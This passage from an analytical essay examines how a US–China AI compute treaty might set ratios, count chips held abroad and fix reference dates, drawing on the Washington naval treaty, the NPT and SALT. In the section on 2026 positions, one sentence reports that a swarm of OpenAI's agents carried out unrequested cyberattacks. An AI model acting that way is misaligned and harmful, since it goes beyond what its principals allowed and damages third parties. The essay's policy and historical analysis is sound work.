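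They also saw the ratio as an insult. Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval adviser, argued that Japan, as a sovereign power, had a right to equality in principle. When his government settled for 60 percent, he reportedly shouted that for him, war with America had begun that day. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who accepted the figure, was not related to him.

The American negotiators had an advantage because their codebreakers were secretly reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, including one that allowed the delegation to fall back to 60 percent if necessary. Herbert Yardley, who had run the codebreaking office, revealed this in a 1931 book that sold widely in Japan.

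The London treaty of 1930 improved Japan's ratio, giving it nearly 70 percent of the American tonnage across cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined, including an equal share of submarines. But it allowed only 60 percent in heavy cruisers, and the naval general staff objected fiercely. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi approved the treaty anyway. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died of the wound the following year.

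From 1934, Japanese negotiators asked for an equal ceiling, which they called a common upper limit, because they thought unequal numbers denied Japan equal standing. The United States had to defend two oceans, so a Japanese navy of the same size would have been clearly superior in the western Pacific. The Americans refused because they thought equal numbers would leave them less secure than Japan.

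Japan's case supports the complaint about pressure better than the other two complaints against a frozen lead. The ratio was not permanent, since Japan could leave the treaty at the end of 1936. It is also doubtful that the United States gained more, because it gave up a fleet that Japan could not have matched. Japan probably did well out of the treaty, but the 5:5:3 ratio was easy for the public to understand, and few people noticed the limits on American bases that Japan had received in return. A deal can serve the follower's interests and still be very hard for its leaders to defend at home. The rise of the militarists in the 1930s had many other causes, so a better ratio might not have kept Japan in the treaty.

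### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is openly unequal. It allows nuclear weapons only to states that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promised never to acquire such weapons.

In return, the other members got a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties agreed to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, though the treaty set no date for it. After 25 years, the members were to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or only for a further period. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states lost their best opportunity to make their continued membership depend on progress towards disarmament.

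Many of them think the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nuclear powers took part. Stockpiles have fallen by more than four-fifths since the 1980s, but the five recognised powers still have their weapons, and none has given a date for eliminating them.

Even so, about 190 states have joined the NPT, so an unequal agreement can attract very wide support. Most members were never likely to build a bomb, and they gained from knowing that their neighbours would not build one. India, which had fought a war with China in 1962 and seen it test a bomb two years later, refused to join. Indian officials condemned the treaty as discriminatory, and after India's own tests in 1998 a senior adviser, Jaswant Singh, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

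India is a better guide to how the weaker side in an AI treaty might behave than the many small countries that gave up a weapon they were not going to make. China is a large state with a rival and the means to compete, as India was. China's own record also suggests it might act as India did. Although the NPT counted China among the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons, China spent years denouncing the treaty as a way for the two superpowers to keep their nuclear monopoly, and did not join until 1992.

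The NPT also shows what can go wrong with a promise to converge. The non-nuclear states had to keep their promise from the first day, while the nuclear states only had to negotiate about disarmament. A converging AI ratio would need numbers and dates for the leader's concessions as well, and the leader would have to make some of them early.

### What treaty law says about threats

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter's principles. The Charter forbids both except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A treaty also has no legal effect if a state's representative signed it because of personal threats, such as blackmail.

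The rule does not cover economic pressure. While governments were drafting the convention, nineteen states proposed defining force to include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that this would put a great many treaties in doubt. The sponsors dropped the amendment, and the conference adopted a separate declaration condemning such coercion. The declaration did not void treaties that result from economic pressure.

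If the United States threatened to bomb China's data centres unless China accepted a ten-to-one freeze, the resulting treaty would be void. If it threatened to stop selling China chips instead, the treaty would almost certainly be valid. A threat to build faster than China would not invalidate the treaty either, because a state may arm itself as it likes unless it has agreed otherwise. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but most lawyers consider its ban on coercion by force to be customary law, which applies to every state.

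A state that claims coercion also needs evidence. In 1973 the International Court of Justice considered a 1961 fishing agreement between Iceland and Britain. Iceland suggested that it had signed under pressure from the British navy. The court accepted that an agreement made under threat of force is void, but said that it could not act on a vague accusation and that the two sides appeared to have negotiated freely.

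The Vienna Convention gives a state a narrower way out of a treaty when circumstances change. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the state's consent, and the change must radically transform what the state still has to do under the treaty. China would find it hard to argue that faster AI progress was unforeseen, since both sides would have signed the treaty because they expected it.

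Under these rules, an unequal AI treaty could be legally binding. But a government that thinks the terms are unjust can still use the treaty's withdrawal clause, as Japan did.

### What each side wanted in 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Under its plan, companies would first bring in outside evaluators with employee-like access. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

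Amodei argued for a plan that would let American companies slow down only by as much as they are ahead of authoritarian countries, chiefly China. He said this could give developers time for safety work without the United States losing its lead. If the companies slowed by more, he warned, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead and could "militarily dominate democracies".

These aims are hard to reconcile with the size of the lead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, but the best American models are only seven or eight months ahead. If American companies used up that lead by slowing down while China continued at full speed, they would gain less than a year and end up level. To gain the full year or two, the United States would need a longer lead or China's agreement. Amodei seems to want both. He would stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment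 to China and crack down on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.

American companies could slow down and stay ahead if Chinese companies slowed down too. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests this would happen if Chinese companies make much of their progress by learning from American models. The essay describes this as speculation and calls for a measure of how much each foreign model derives from American ones. American companies also use techniques invented by Chinese companies, so Chinese companies would probably slow down less than American ones.

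Anthropic had argued in May that talks with China go best when the United States has a large advantage. It wants that lead partly for safety, noting that only 3 of China's 13 top AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025 and warning that a close race would push both countries to release models too soon. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of implying without evidence that people in China don't care about losing control of AI. Anthropic's figure is some evidence of weaker safety practices in China but little evidence of what Chinese researchers believe, and Anthropic itself says that a growing number of them are concerned.

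A larger lead might also cause the conflict that a limit is meant to prevent. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its time to act is running out. He cites a 2025 report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to a lasting advantage. This is the preventive motive that Fearon and Powell describe, with China as the declining state.

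Chinese commentators mostly took the American debate as an attempt to hold their country back. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, collected several such reactions for the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a country finding it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would do so. Anthropic later delayed its next model, which counts against that prediction. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings about runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, was more careful, criticising fear-mongering and "vicious competition" without ruling out an agreement.

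A newspaper of this kind chooses experts who support the official line, so the article is better evidence of how Beijing wants to present the issue than of what Chinese experts think. But resentment of American dominance also appears outside official media. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translated a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu feared a future in which Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever, and wanted everyone to have open and cheap access to it.

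The two conditions that Chinese state television set for talks in late August fit this complaint. One was that security threats be kept separate from technological competition. Amodei's plan would have trouble meeting it, because the plan presents slower development and a continued American lead as parts of the same policy. The other was that rules bind American companies too. The broadcaster singled out Anthropic, and said Washington should investigate its own companies and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already done most of this. Several states are investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. The Center's view seems generous, since the federal government's arrangement for vetting new models is still secret.

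The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause would require leading developers in several countries to agree "to stop under the same conditions". Even under the same conditions, the company that was ahead when everyone stopped would stay ahead.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. China has little reason to sign if it expects to catch up by racing, but it might prefer a limit with better terms if it expects the United States to hold it back.

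Such threats are lawful if they involve only trade, but they would strengthen the complaint that China had agreed under pressure. They would work only if the United States were willing to stop throttling once China signed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, says American policy is split between bargaining over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects the outcome to fall somewhere in between. If the United States kept the controls during talks, as Amodei wants, its negotiators would have a threat but little to offer in exchange.

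Goldstein and Salib's point concerns permanent second place, so it leaves room for a ratio that starts unequal and converges over time. The schedule for closing the gap would have to cover export controls as well as quotas. If a treaty allowed China 5 million chips while American law still blocked their sale, China could fill its quota only as fast as it could make or smuggle chips.

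## Counting allies and third countries

An American company can own AI chips in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese company. A treaty that sets a ratio of American to Chinese compute therefore needs an attribution rule to determine whether those chips count toward the American total, the Chinese total, both or neither. Without one, the two governments could count every chip honestly and still disagree about whether either had broken the treaty.

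### Five rules applied to the same chips

Suppose state A has 60 units of compute at home, and its companies own another 20 in a third country. A's allies own 15. State B has 15 units at home and rents 5 of the 20 that A's companies own abroad. The last column shows where A would stand under a treaty that allowed it five times as much compute as B.

| Rule | A unit counts towards | A | B | Ratio | A under a 5:1 limit |
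|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The state where it stands | 60 | 15 | 4:1 | 15 to spare |
| Ownership | The home state of the company that owns it | 80 | 15 | 5.3:1 | 5 over |
| Alliance | The owner's home state and that state's allies | 95 | 15 | 6.3:1 | 20 over |
| User | The home state of whoever decides what it runs | 75 | 20 | 3.75:1 | 25 to spare |
| Legal control | The state whose orders the operator must obey | 60 to 95 | 15 | 4:1 to 6.3:1 | Depends on the law |

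Counting by legal control gives a range because several states may have a claim on the same data centre. If the third country's courts have final authority, A controls only its 60 units at home. If A's law also binds its companies abroad, it controls 80, and if it can impose conditions on chips it has sold to its allies, it may control all 95. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, show that ownership and location can differ widely. Swiss companies take part in nine of the supply-chain activities they track, but only one of the nine takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies take part in only one activity, although four take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov caution that neither ownership nor location is enough to establish government control.

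The user rule also needs to define "user" carefully. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its products. If "user" meant the person typing a question, a good deal of American compute would count towards India and Brazil. Defining the user as whoever chooses the programs avoids this.

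A would argue for the user rule, which makes its lead look smallest, and would probably settle for the location rule. B would argue for the alliance rule. If A could mix the rules, it would count itself by location and B by use. That gives 60 to 20, or 3:1, and leaves out 15 of A's own units abroad, which would count towards nobody. The third country would like the location rule too, because A's companies could then expand there without using up A's quota. A's allies would resist the alliance rule, since A would have to ration compute among them.

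Negotiators could adjust the ratio to suit whichever counting rule they chose. A ratio of 4:1 by location and one of 6.3:1 by alliance could cover the same chips on the day of signing, but they would allow different changes afterwards. Under the location rule, A's companies could build another 100 units abroad and the official ratio would stay at 4:1. Under the ownership rule, B could rent as many chips as it could afford, and a company from A could sell its data centre to a foreign firm and lease it back. The user rule closes these gaps but is the hardest to check, because a lease can change hands in a day and a front company can sign it. The alliance rule makes A responsible for its allies' decisions. If its allies doubled their 15 units and B built nothing, A would have to scrap 15 of its own to keep the ratio at 6.3:1.

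The best rule also depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. In peacetime, B can use 20 units. But if relations between the two states broke down, A would order its companies to cut B off, and the balance would immediately become 80 to 15. Ownership and legal control therefore matter more than use when the concern is breakout. The third country could also seize the data centres on its soil. It would then hold 20 units, more than B, although no rule in the table counts it as a competitor.

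### How earlier talks counted allies

The Washington treaty of 1922 gave the whole British Empire one quota of 525,000 tons. Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and India each had a delegate sign for it, but their ships counted toward the shared quota. Australia had its own navy, but the treaty put its leading ship, the battlecruiser *Australia*, on the British scrapping list, and the Australians sank it off Sydney in 1924. A single quota was reasonable because the empire's main fleets had fought under British command in the First World War.

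Britain also had an alliance with Japan, and under the ratio their combined fleets would have had 840,000 tons to America's 525,000. To address this, the conference replaced the alliance with a much looser treaty among four powers. The United States won't dissolve NATO to simplify counting chips, so that option isn't available for AI.

In the nuclear talks that began in 1969, the Soviet Union wanted to count every American weapon that could reach Soviet territory. That included "forward-based systems", the negotiators' term for aircraft based in Europe and Asia and on carriers. The Americans replied that these aircraft defended allies, and that the Soviet definition left out the Soviet missiles aimed at those allies. The resulting SALT I agreements did not limit the aircraft.

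Soviet negotiators also wanted to count the missile submarines of Britain and France. In May 1972 they declared that the United States and its NATO allies could have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers. The United States had 41 submarines with 656 launchers, which left 9 submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. If the allies built more, the Soviet Union claimed the right to add as many of its own. The Americans rejected the statement, so it was never part of the agreement. The proposal is still a useful model because it leaves allies uncounted as long as they stay near their current level.

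The demand came back in 1982, when the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to reduce his medium-range missiles in Europe to 162, the number that Britain and France had between them. Both countries insisted that their forces were independent and that Washington could not bargain over them. Mikhail Gorbachev eventually dropped the demand, and the intermediate-range missile treaty he signed in 1987 did not limit British or French weapons. The negotiators had more trouble with 72 missiles that belonged to West Germany but carried American warheads. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved this outside the treaty by promising to scrap them once the superpowers had scrapped theirs.

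Moscow could concede because the allied forces were small. The 144 allied launchers of 1972 compare with about 2,358 Soviet ones. Allied forces matter more when limits are lower. By 2025 Britain and France had about 515 warheads, including those in storage, a third of the 1,550 that New START allowed Russia to deploy. President Vladimir Putin cited the two arsenals when he suspended Russia's participation in 2023.

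China has refused to join US–Russian limits. In 2020 Fu Cong, who ran arms control at its foreign ministry, said China would happily take part if the United States came down to China's level. The American stockpile was then many times larger. By 2025 China had roughly 600 warheads, more than double the Pentagon's estimate for 2020. Maurer and Maurer argue that China is aiming for near-parity and won't accept real limits until it gets there. A state with a small but growing force has good reason to stay out while the leaders limit theirs. In an AI agreement, China would be one of the leaders, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), India or Japan might have reason to stay out.

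### American chips in the Gulf and Chinese tenants abroad

The largest test of an attribution rule may be in Abu Dhabi, where the United States and the UAE announced plans in 2025 for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus. The researcher Lennart Heim, quoted in ChinaTalk, estimated that it could support 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips. A B200 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so the finished campus could hold about 5.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the whole of China has about 2 million H100-equivalents.

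Bloomberg reported that American companies would get 80 percent of the chips going to the UAE and the Emirati company G42 would get 20 percent. G42 is building the first part of the campus, which OpenAI and Oracle are to run. The location rule would assign the whole site to the UAE, which would not be a party to a treaty between Washington and Beijing, while the user rule would assign most of it to the United States. ChinaTalk criticised David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, for seeming to regard G42's chips as American because an American company had designed them, a standard that would also make Nvidia's chips in Beijing American.

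ChinaTalk points out that the Emirati government could cut the campus's power at any time. Doing so wouldn't require the ability to run the chips, which takes staff, software and spare parts. Control is therefore divided, and a treaty that counted the whole campus toward one side would misstate who controls it in a crisis.

Chinese companies rent chips that they cannot legally import. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, describes leases between Nscale, a British company, and customers including ByteDance and Tencent. Tencent will use 6,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Those chips have a British owner, a Chinese user and an Indonesian location, and are subject to American export law. They amount to roughly 1 percent of China's estimated stock, but there are many such deals.

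American and Chinese technology giants are both putting billions of dollars into data centres in Malaysia, according to *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026). *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. It also reports that many Chinese developers now train their models abroad and run the finished ones at home. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training its models on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

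American export law has mostly regulated chips by where they are located. According to Epoch AI, as of April 2026 it generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips outside China, with some restrictions on who they were and what they did. Washington has been moving towards regulating chips by who uses them. In January, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would treat remote access to a chip like an export of the chip, but the Senate has not yet passed it. In November, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to rent more capacity before the rules tightened.

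It is hard to establish where equipment is located. Nvidia bills about 22 percent of its sales to Singapore, but says that over 99 percent of that equipment goes elsewhere. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz writes in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that the gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling. An agreement that relied on Malaysia's export records would have missed most of these servers.

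Disputes over which chips to count for China would change the ratio more than disputes over which to count for the United States, because China's total is much smaller. Epoch AI finds that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. If the alliance rule counted every chip in the rest of the world as American, which is plainly too many, the ratio would rise only to 9 to 1. Smuggled chips probably make up a third of China's compute, and adding them to a count that omits them would cut a ratio of 14 to 1 to about 9 to 1. American companies would have to give up a third of their chips to lower the ratio by the same amount.

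### Pax Silica and the chip makers

China could point to Pax Silica, a group the US State Department set up in December 2025 to protect the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on, as a reason for counting America's partners. On November 15, 2026, the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain signed a declaration and proposed five working groups, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration doesn't name China, though it refers to economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the group an exclusive small circle.

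Some Americans want to pool this capacity. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. China's case for the alliance rule grows stronger as more governments act on such advice.

But Pax Silica is currently a poor basis for a quota. Its founding declaration is non-binding, according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*. India has no defence treaty with the United States and would not let Washington decide how many chips it may own. Saudi Arabia is outside the group but has its own large AI deal with Washington, as Gulf News' *Major move* notes, so membership is not a reliable guide to which countries can get American chips. A fairer test would be whether the United States can run its own work on a partner's machines.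 The user rule already covers that, and a clause like the Soviet one of 1972 could address a sudden build-up by allies.

States that supply chips or the machines that make them need different treatment. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands own little of the world's AI compute, so they would barely count under any of the five rules. But they could decide whether anyone else's total grows. According to Epoch AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for the leading AI chips and joins them to their memory. South Korean companies make most of that memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, which the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls a bottleneck.

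Under the law of treaties, an agreement between the United States and China cannot bind any of these places without their consent. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026, partly to keep its leading role in the chip industry, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026). It would presumably want something in return for selling fewer chipmaking machines.

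Taiwan, which has attended Pax Silica meetings without signing, is the most awkward case. China claims the island as its territory and would not sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as an American ally. The United States would not let Taiwan be counted in China's quota. Negotiators could list Taiwan's data centres separately and say nothing about sovereignty. The World Trade Organization did something similar when it admitted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory".

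### When an outsider could catch up

A cap on single training runs gives the parties almost no protection against outsiders. If G42 got a fifth of the planned Abu Dhabi chips and could use them together, it could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about half an hour. Outsiders would take longer to catch up in total compute, but a freeze would make this easier because chipmakers would lose their two biggest national markets and look for other buyers.

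Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the total was about 20 million. The total had tripled within the year, so about 13 million were new. If the United States and China stopped buying and output stayed at the 2025 rate, factories would need about two months to supply an outsider with as much compute as China has, and a little over a year to supply as much as the five largest American owners have combined.

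No outsider could install chips that fast. At the Abu Dhabi campus's ratio of chips to power, matching China would take about 1.8 gigawatts, and matching the five American companies would take about 12. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the total for all data centres in Europe, the Middle East and Africa at around 14 gigawatts. Finke notes that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale AI data centre takes 12 months. A rich state with spare electricity and unrestricted supplies could therefore match China's hardware in perhaps one to two years, but would need much longer to match America's.

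An outsider would need researchers and good methods as well as hardware, but it could start from the strong Chinese models that anyone can download. The weaker party has more to fear because an outsider would overtake it first. The most likely outsiders are also on better terms with Washington than with Beijing, so China would probably press harder for controls on them.

### Offering a quota, denying chips or doing nothing

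The parties could safely ignore most countries, which have neither the money nor the electricity to affect the balance. Exempting small stocks would avoid a great deal of inspection, but the exemption would need a limit on the combined total. In the worked case, fifteen exempt states with one unit each would together hold as much as B, and A's companies could own all of it.

Denying chips to third countries would be effective for now because so few companies make them. Both parties and the supplying states would have to take part. China could breach the embargo only on a small scale at first, since Huawei's output is so much smaller than Nvidia's. But an embargo by the two leading powers would look like a cartel. India's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests how a large, capable state might respond, and denial would give such a state a strong reason to develop its own chips.

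A quota gives a country outside the treaty something to lose. Britain tried this with Germany, which was outside the Washington treaty and had begun to rearm openly. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build up to 35 percent of British naval tonnage. Britain had not consulted France, which was furious. Germany renounced the agreement in April 1939. Every existing party would need to approve an outsider's quota, because it affects them all. For example, if the UAE received 5 units and lent them to American companies, China would reasonably want to count them toward the American total.

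The most workable arrangement is probably to offer a guaranteed supply of chips, up to a quota, to the handful of states that could catch up within a few years. In return, those states would accept inspections and agree not to lend either party computing capacity that would take it over its own limit. States that refused would get no chips. Finke likewise expects parties to put pressure on states that stay out. If an outsider caught up anyway, the parties would need a way to raise their own limits or leave the agreement.

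The threat to withhold chips is weakest against the places that make them, since South Korea or Taiwan could keep part of its own output. But neither can make advanced AI chips alone, because both depend on Dutch machines and TSMC's customers depend on Korean memory. An embargo on one supplier could still work if the other suppliers kept to it, though it would also interrupt the supply of chips to everyone else.

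## Fixing the starting date and preventing a rush to build

Once negotiators have agreed whose chips to count, they have to choose the day to count them, known as the reference date. If that date is in the future, the prospect of a cap can speed up the race it is meant to stop, because both states can buy more chips before the date arrives.

### What a future date rewards

Suppose A holds 100 units of compute and B holds 40. They agree to base each side's quota on its share of their combined compute one year from now. The table shows B's share if either side doubles its stock before then.

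| | B stays at 40 | B doubles to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays at 100 | 29% | 44% |
| A doubles to 200 | 17% | 29% |

Each side gets a larger share by doubling its chips, whether or not the other does the same. If both double, their shares stay the same, both have paid for the extra chips, and the treaty starts with 280 units instead of 140.

A chip becomes obsolete within several years, but the quota a state gains by owning it lasts as long as the treaty. Suppose the treaty also fixes the combined total at 140 units. If only B doubles its stock, from 40 units to 80, its quota rises from 40 to 62 and A's falls from 100 to 78. B has to give up 18 of its 80 units, but its quota is still 22 units larger than if it had not built up. B might therefore buy chips it has no other use for.

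Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, China's limit on HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, depends partly on its output from 2020 to 2022. Chinese manufacturers expected their government to divide the national quota according to each company's output in those years, so they expanded production and sold gas at a loss to win a larger share. American AI companies might rush to build in the same way if they expected the US government to divide a national compute quota according to how much compute each company held, even if the government wanted to avoid a race.

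### Removing the reward

If limits are based on what each side held at a past date, new purchases do not raise a side's allowance. The side that has grown faster since that date will object, and its objection becomes more serious the earlier the date is. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a date one year back could leave two-thirds of the compute uncounted. Negotiators could reduce this problem by using the past date only to set the ratio between the two sides' holdings, and setting the total from holdings on the day of signing.

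A past date is also harder to verify, because inspectors can count the chips in a building today but not the ones that were there last year. They would have to work from sales records, customs data and electricity bills. Each state would want to exaggerate what it used to own, whereas states usually have a reason to hide weapons from inspectors. China would have to choose between declaring its smuggled chips, which would expose its suppliers, and leaving them out, which would reduce its quota.

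Another solution is to set quotas that don't depend on holdings, such as 100 units for A and 50 for B. Inspectors then only need to count current holdings. But until the two sides agree on the numbers, each can still build up its holdings to argue for a larger quota. One side will also have to accept a smaller quota than it would have received based on its holdings.

Requiring states to scrap every chip above their quota makes late purchases a loss, because chips bought to influence the talks may have to be destroyed. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, each million surplus chips would cost $31 billion, and the private companies that own most of them would demand compensation. Inspectors would have to check that the chips worked before watching their destruction. The treaty would also have to define scrapping carefully, since the Washington treaty let navies turn some condemned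 battlecruisers into aircraft carriers.

### Hughes's proposal to stop at once

Charles Evans Hughes combined several of these methods in his opening speech at Washington on November 12, 1921. He offered to scrap all 15 capital ships the United States was building (U.S. Senate, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). The U.S. government had already spent more than $330 million on them, and some were over 80 percent complete. Under his proposal, navies could finish cruisers and other smaller warships only if they had laid the keels by November 11, the day before he spoke. He also proposed that no navy make parts for a replacement ship before formally authorising the ship.

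Hughes's audience had expected something much milder. *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) reports that most informed observers thought any deal would let the United States finish its building programme. Britain was resigned to building at least eight capital ships in response. The result would have been an agreed build-up, much like the later SALT agreements, but stopping at once turned it into a cut.

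Hughes still had to decide how to count unfinished ships. According to a news report from that month in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, a ship 50 percent complete counted as half a ship. This favoured the United States, which had so many under construction. Both sides said they were measuring existing strength, but they reached different figures. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)* shows that Hughes told his ambassador in Tokyo that, with unfinished ships counted this way, Japan's strength was closer to 50 percent of America's than to the 60 percent he was offering. Japan's delegates initially put it at 70.5 percent, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021).

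Giving credit for unfinished ships also encourages states to order ships they don't intend to build. Britain ordered four huge capital ships a few weeks before the conference. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, historians agree that Britain ordered them purely as bargaining counters and that the Treasury never meant to pay for them. Hughes's plan nevertheless counted them as a British sacrifice of 172,000 tons. If an AI treaty gave credit for chips on order, companies could place enormous orders and cancel them later.

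The hardest dispute was over the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes listed it as launched but unfinished, so Japan would have to scrap it. Japan replied that it had put the ship into service on October 24, less than three weeks before the speech. Goldstein and Maurer say Japan had hurried to complete it so that the conference would have to accept it. Governments had known since the summer that a conference was coming, so they had time to rush construction even though the proposal to stop at once was a surprise.

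The *Mutsu* was popular in Japan, where schoolchildren had helped to pay for it. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, pleaded to keep it because of intense feeling at home, according to Papers Past's *Disarmament*. Hughes gave way, but he and the British wanted ships to match. Austen Chamberlain explained to the House of Commons the following May that, with the *Mutsu*, Japan would have two battleships whose design reflected the lessons of Jutland, the 1916 naval battle (Hansard, 1922). The United States therefore insisted on completing two more of its own, and Britain then had to build two to keep the ratio.

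The one exception led to five extra battleships. To make room for them, Japan scrapped one older ship, the United States two and Britain four. The ratio survived, but keeping it required more building, and the three fleets ended up more modern than Hughes had intended. An AI treaty could face the same problem if one side finished an important data centre or model just before the talks and refused to give it up.

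### The tests before the 1958 moratorium

A deadline set in advance produced a much bigger rush in 1958. On August 22 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year, starting ten weeks later on October 31, if the Soviet Union did not test either. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada between September 12 and October 30. The Soviet Union had announced its own halt in March, after finishing a series of tests. It resumed testing in the autumn and tested twice more in early November before stopping.

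The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 116 tests in 1958, compared with 55 in 1957. The deadline caused only part of the increase, since the United States had planned a long series in the Pacific before Eisenhower made his offer. The autumn rush perhaps added 50 or 60 tests.

The pause then lasted until the Soviet Union broke it in September 1961. At the 1957 rate, the three countries would have carried out more than 150 tests in that time, so the moratorium probably prevented far more tests than it provoked. But weapons designers had presumably given priority to the tests they needed most, and they could spend the pause studying the results. The moratorium therefore restricted them less than a count of tests suggests.

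### Weapons built as bargaining chips

During SALT, American officials argued for building several new weapons as bargaining chips to trade away, with mixed results.

Missile defence is the best example in support of the argument. In 1967 Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected limits on it. President Nixon then proposed Safeguard, a system with up to 12 sites, and the Senate let it go ahead in 1969 only after a tied vote. When senators tried to cut it the next year, the administration said this would weaken American negotiators. By then the Soviet Union was eager for a limit, and the 1972 treaty allowed each side only two sites, later reduced to one.

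Nixon did give up most of Safeguard, so in this case the trade was real. But both governments may have been giving up systems they would soon have abandoned. Many Americans doubted that Safeguard would work, and Congress decided to close the only completed site almost as soon as it opened. The Soviet Union had already cut back its system around Moscow before the talks began.

The United States, by contrast, kept its long-range cruise missiles. In 1973 Henry Kissinger urged a reluctant Pentagon to keep developing them, partly to have something to trade. The military then discovered how cheap and accurate they could be, and resisted giving them up. SALT II limited the bombers that carried them and delayed deployment on land and at sea, but the United States began putting them on bombers in the early 1980s. Likewise, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird made his support for the SALT I agreements conditional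 on funding for the Trident submarine, which is still in service.

One group of cruise missiles did get traded away. In 1979 NATO decided to place 464 of them in Europe, along with other American missiles, unless talks made them unnecessary. Deployment began in 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. Four years later the two sides agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles of that range. NATO had stated from the start what it wanted in exchange, which may be why these missiles did not become permanent. A change of Soviet leader also helped, so the agreement can't be credited to the deployment alone.

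A bargaining chip is easiest to trade when its owner doesn't much want it, but then the other side has less reason to make concessions for it. If it proves useful, the people who build and operate it will lobby to keep it. American AI companies would have far more to lose from giving up advanced chips than the US Army had from giving up its Safeguard missile defense system.

### Stockpiling AI chips

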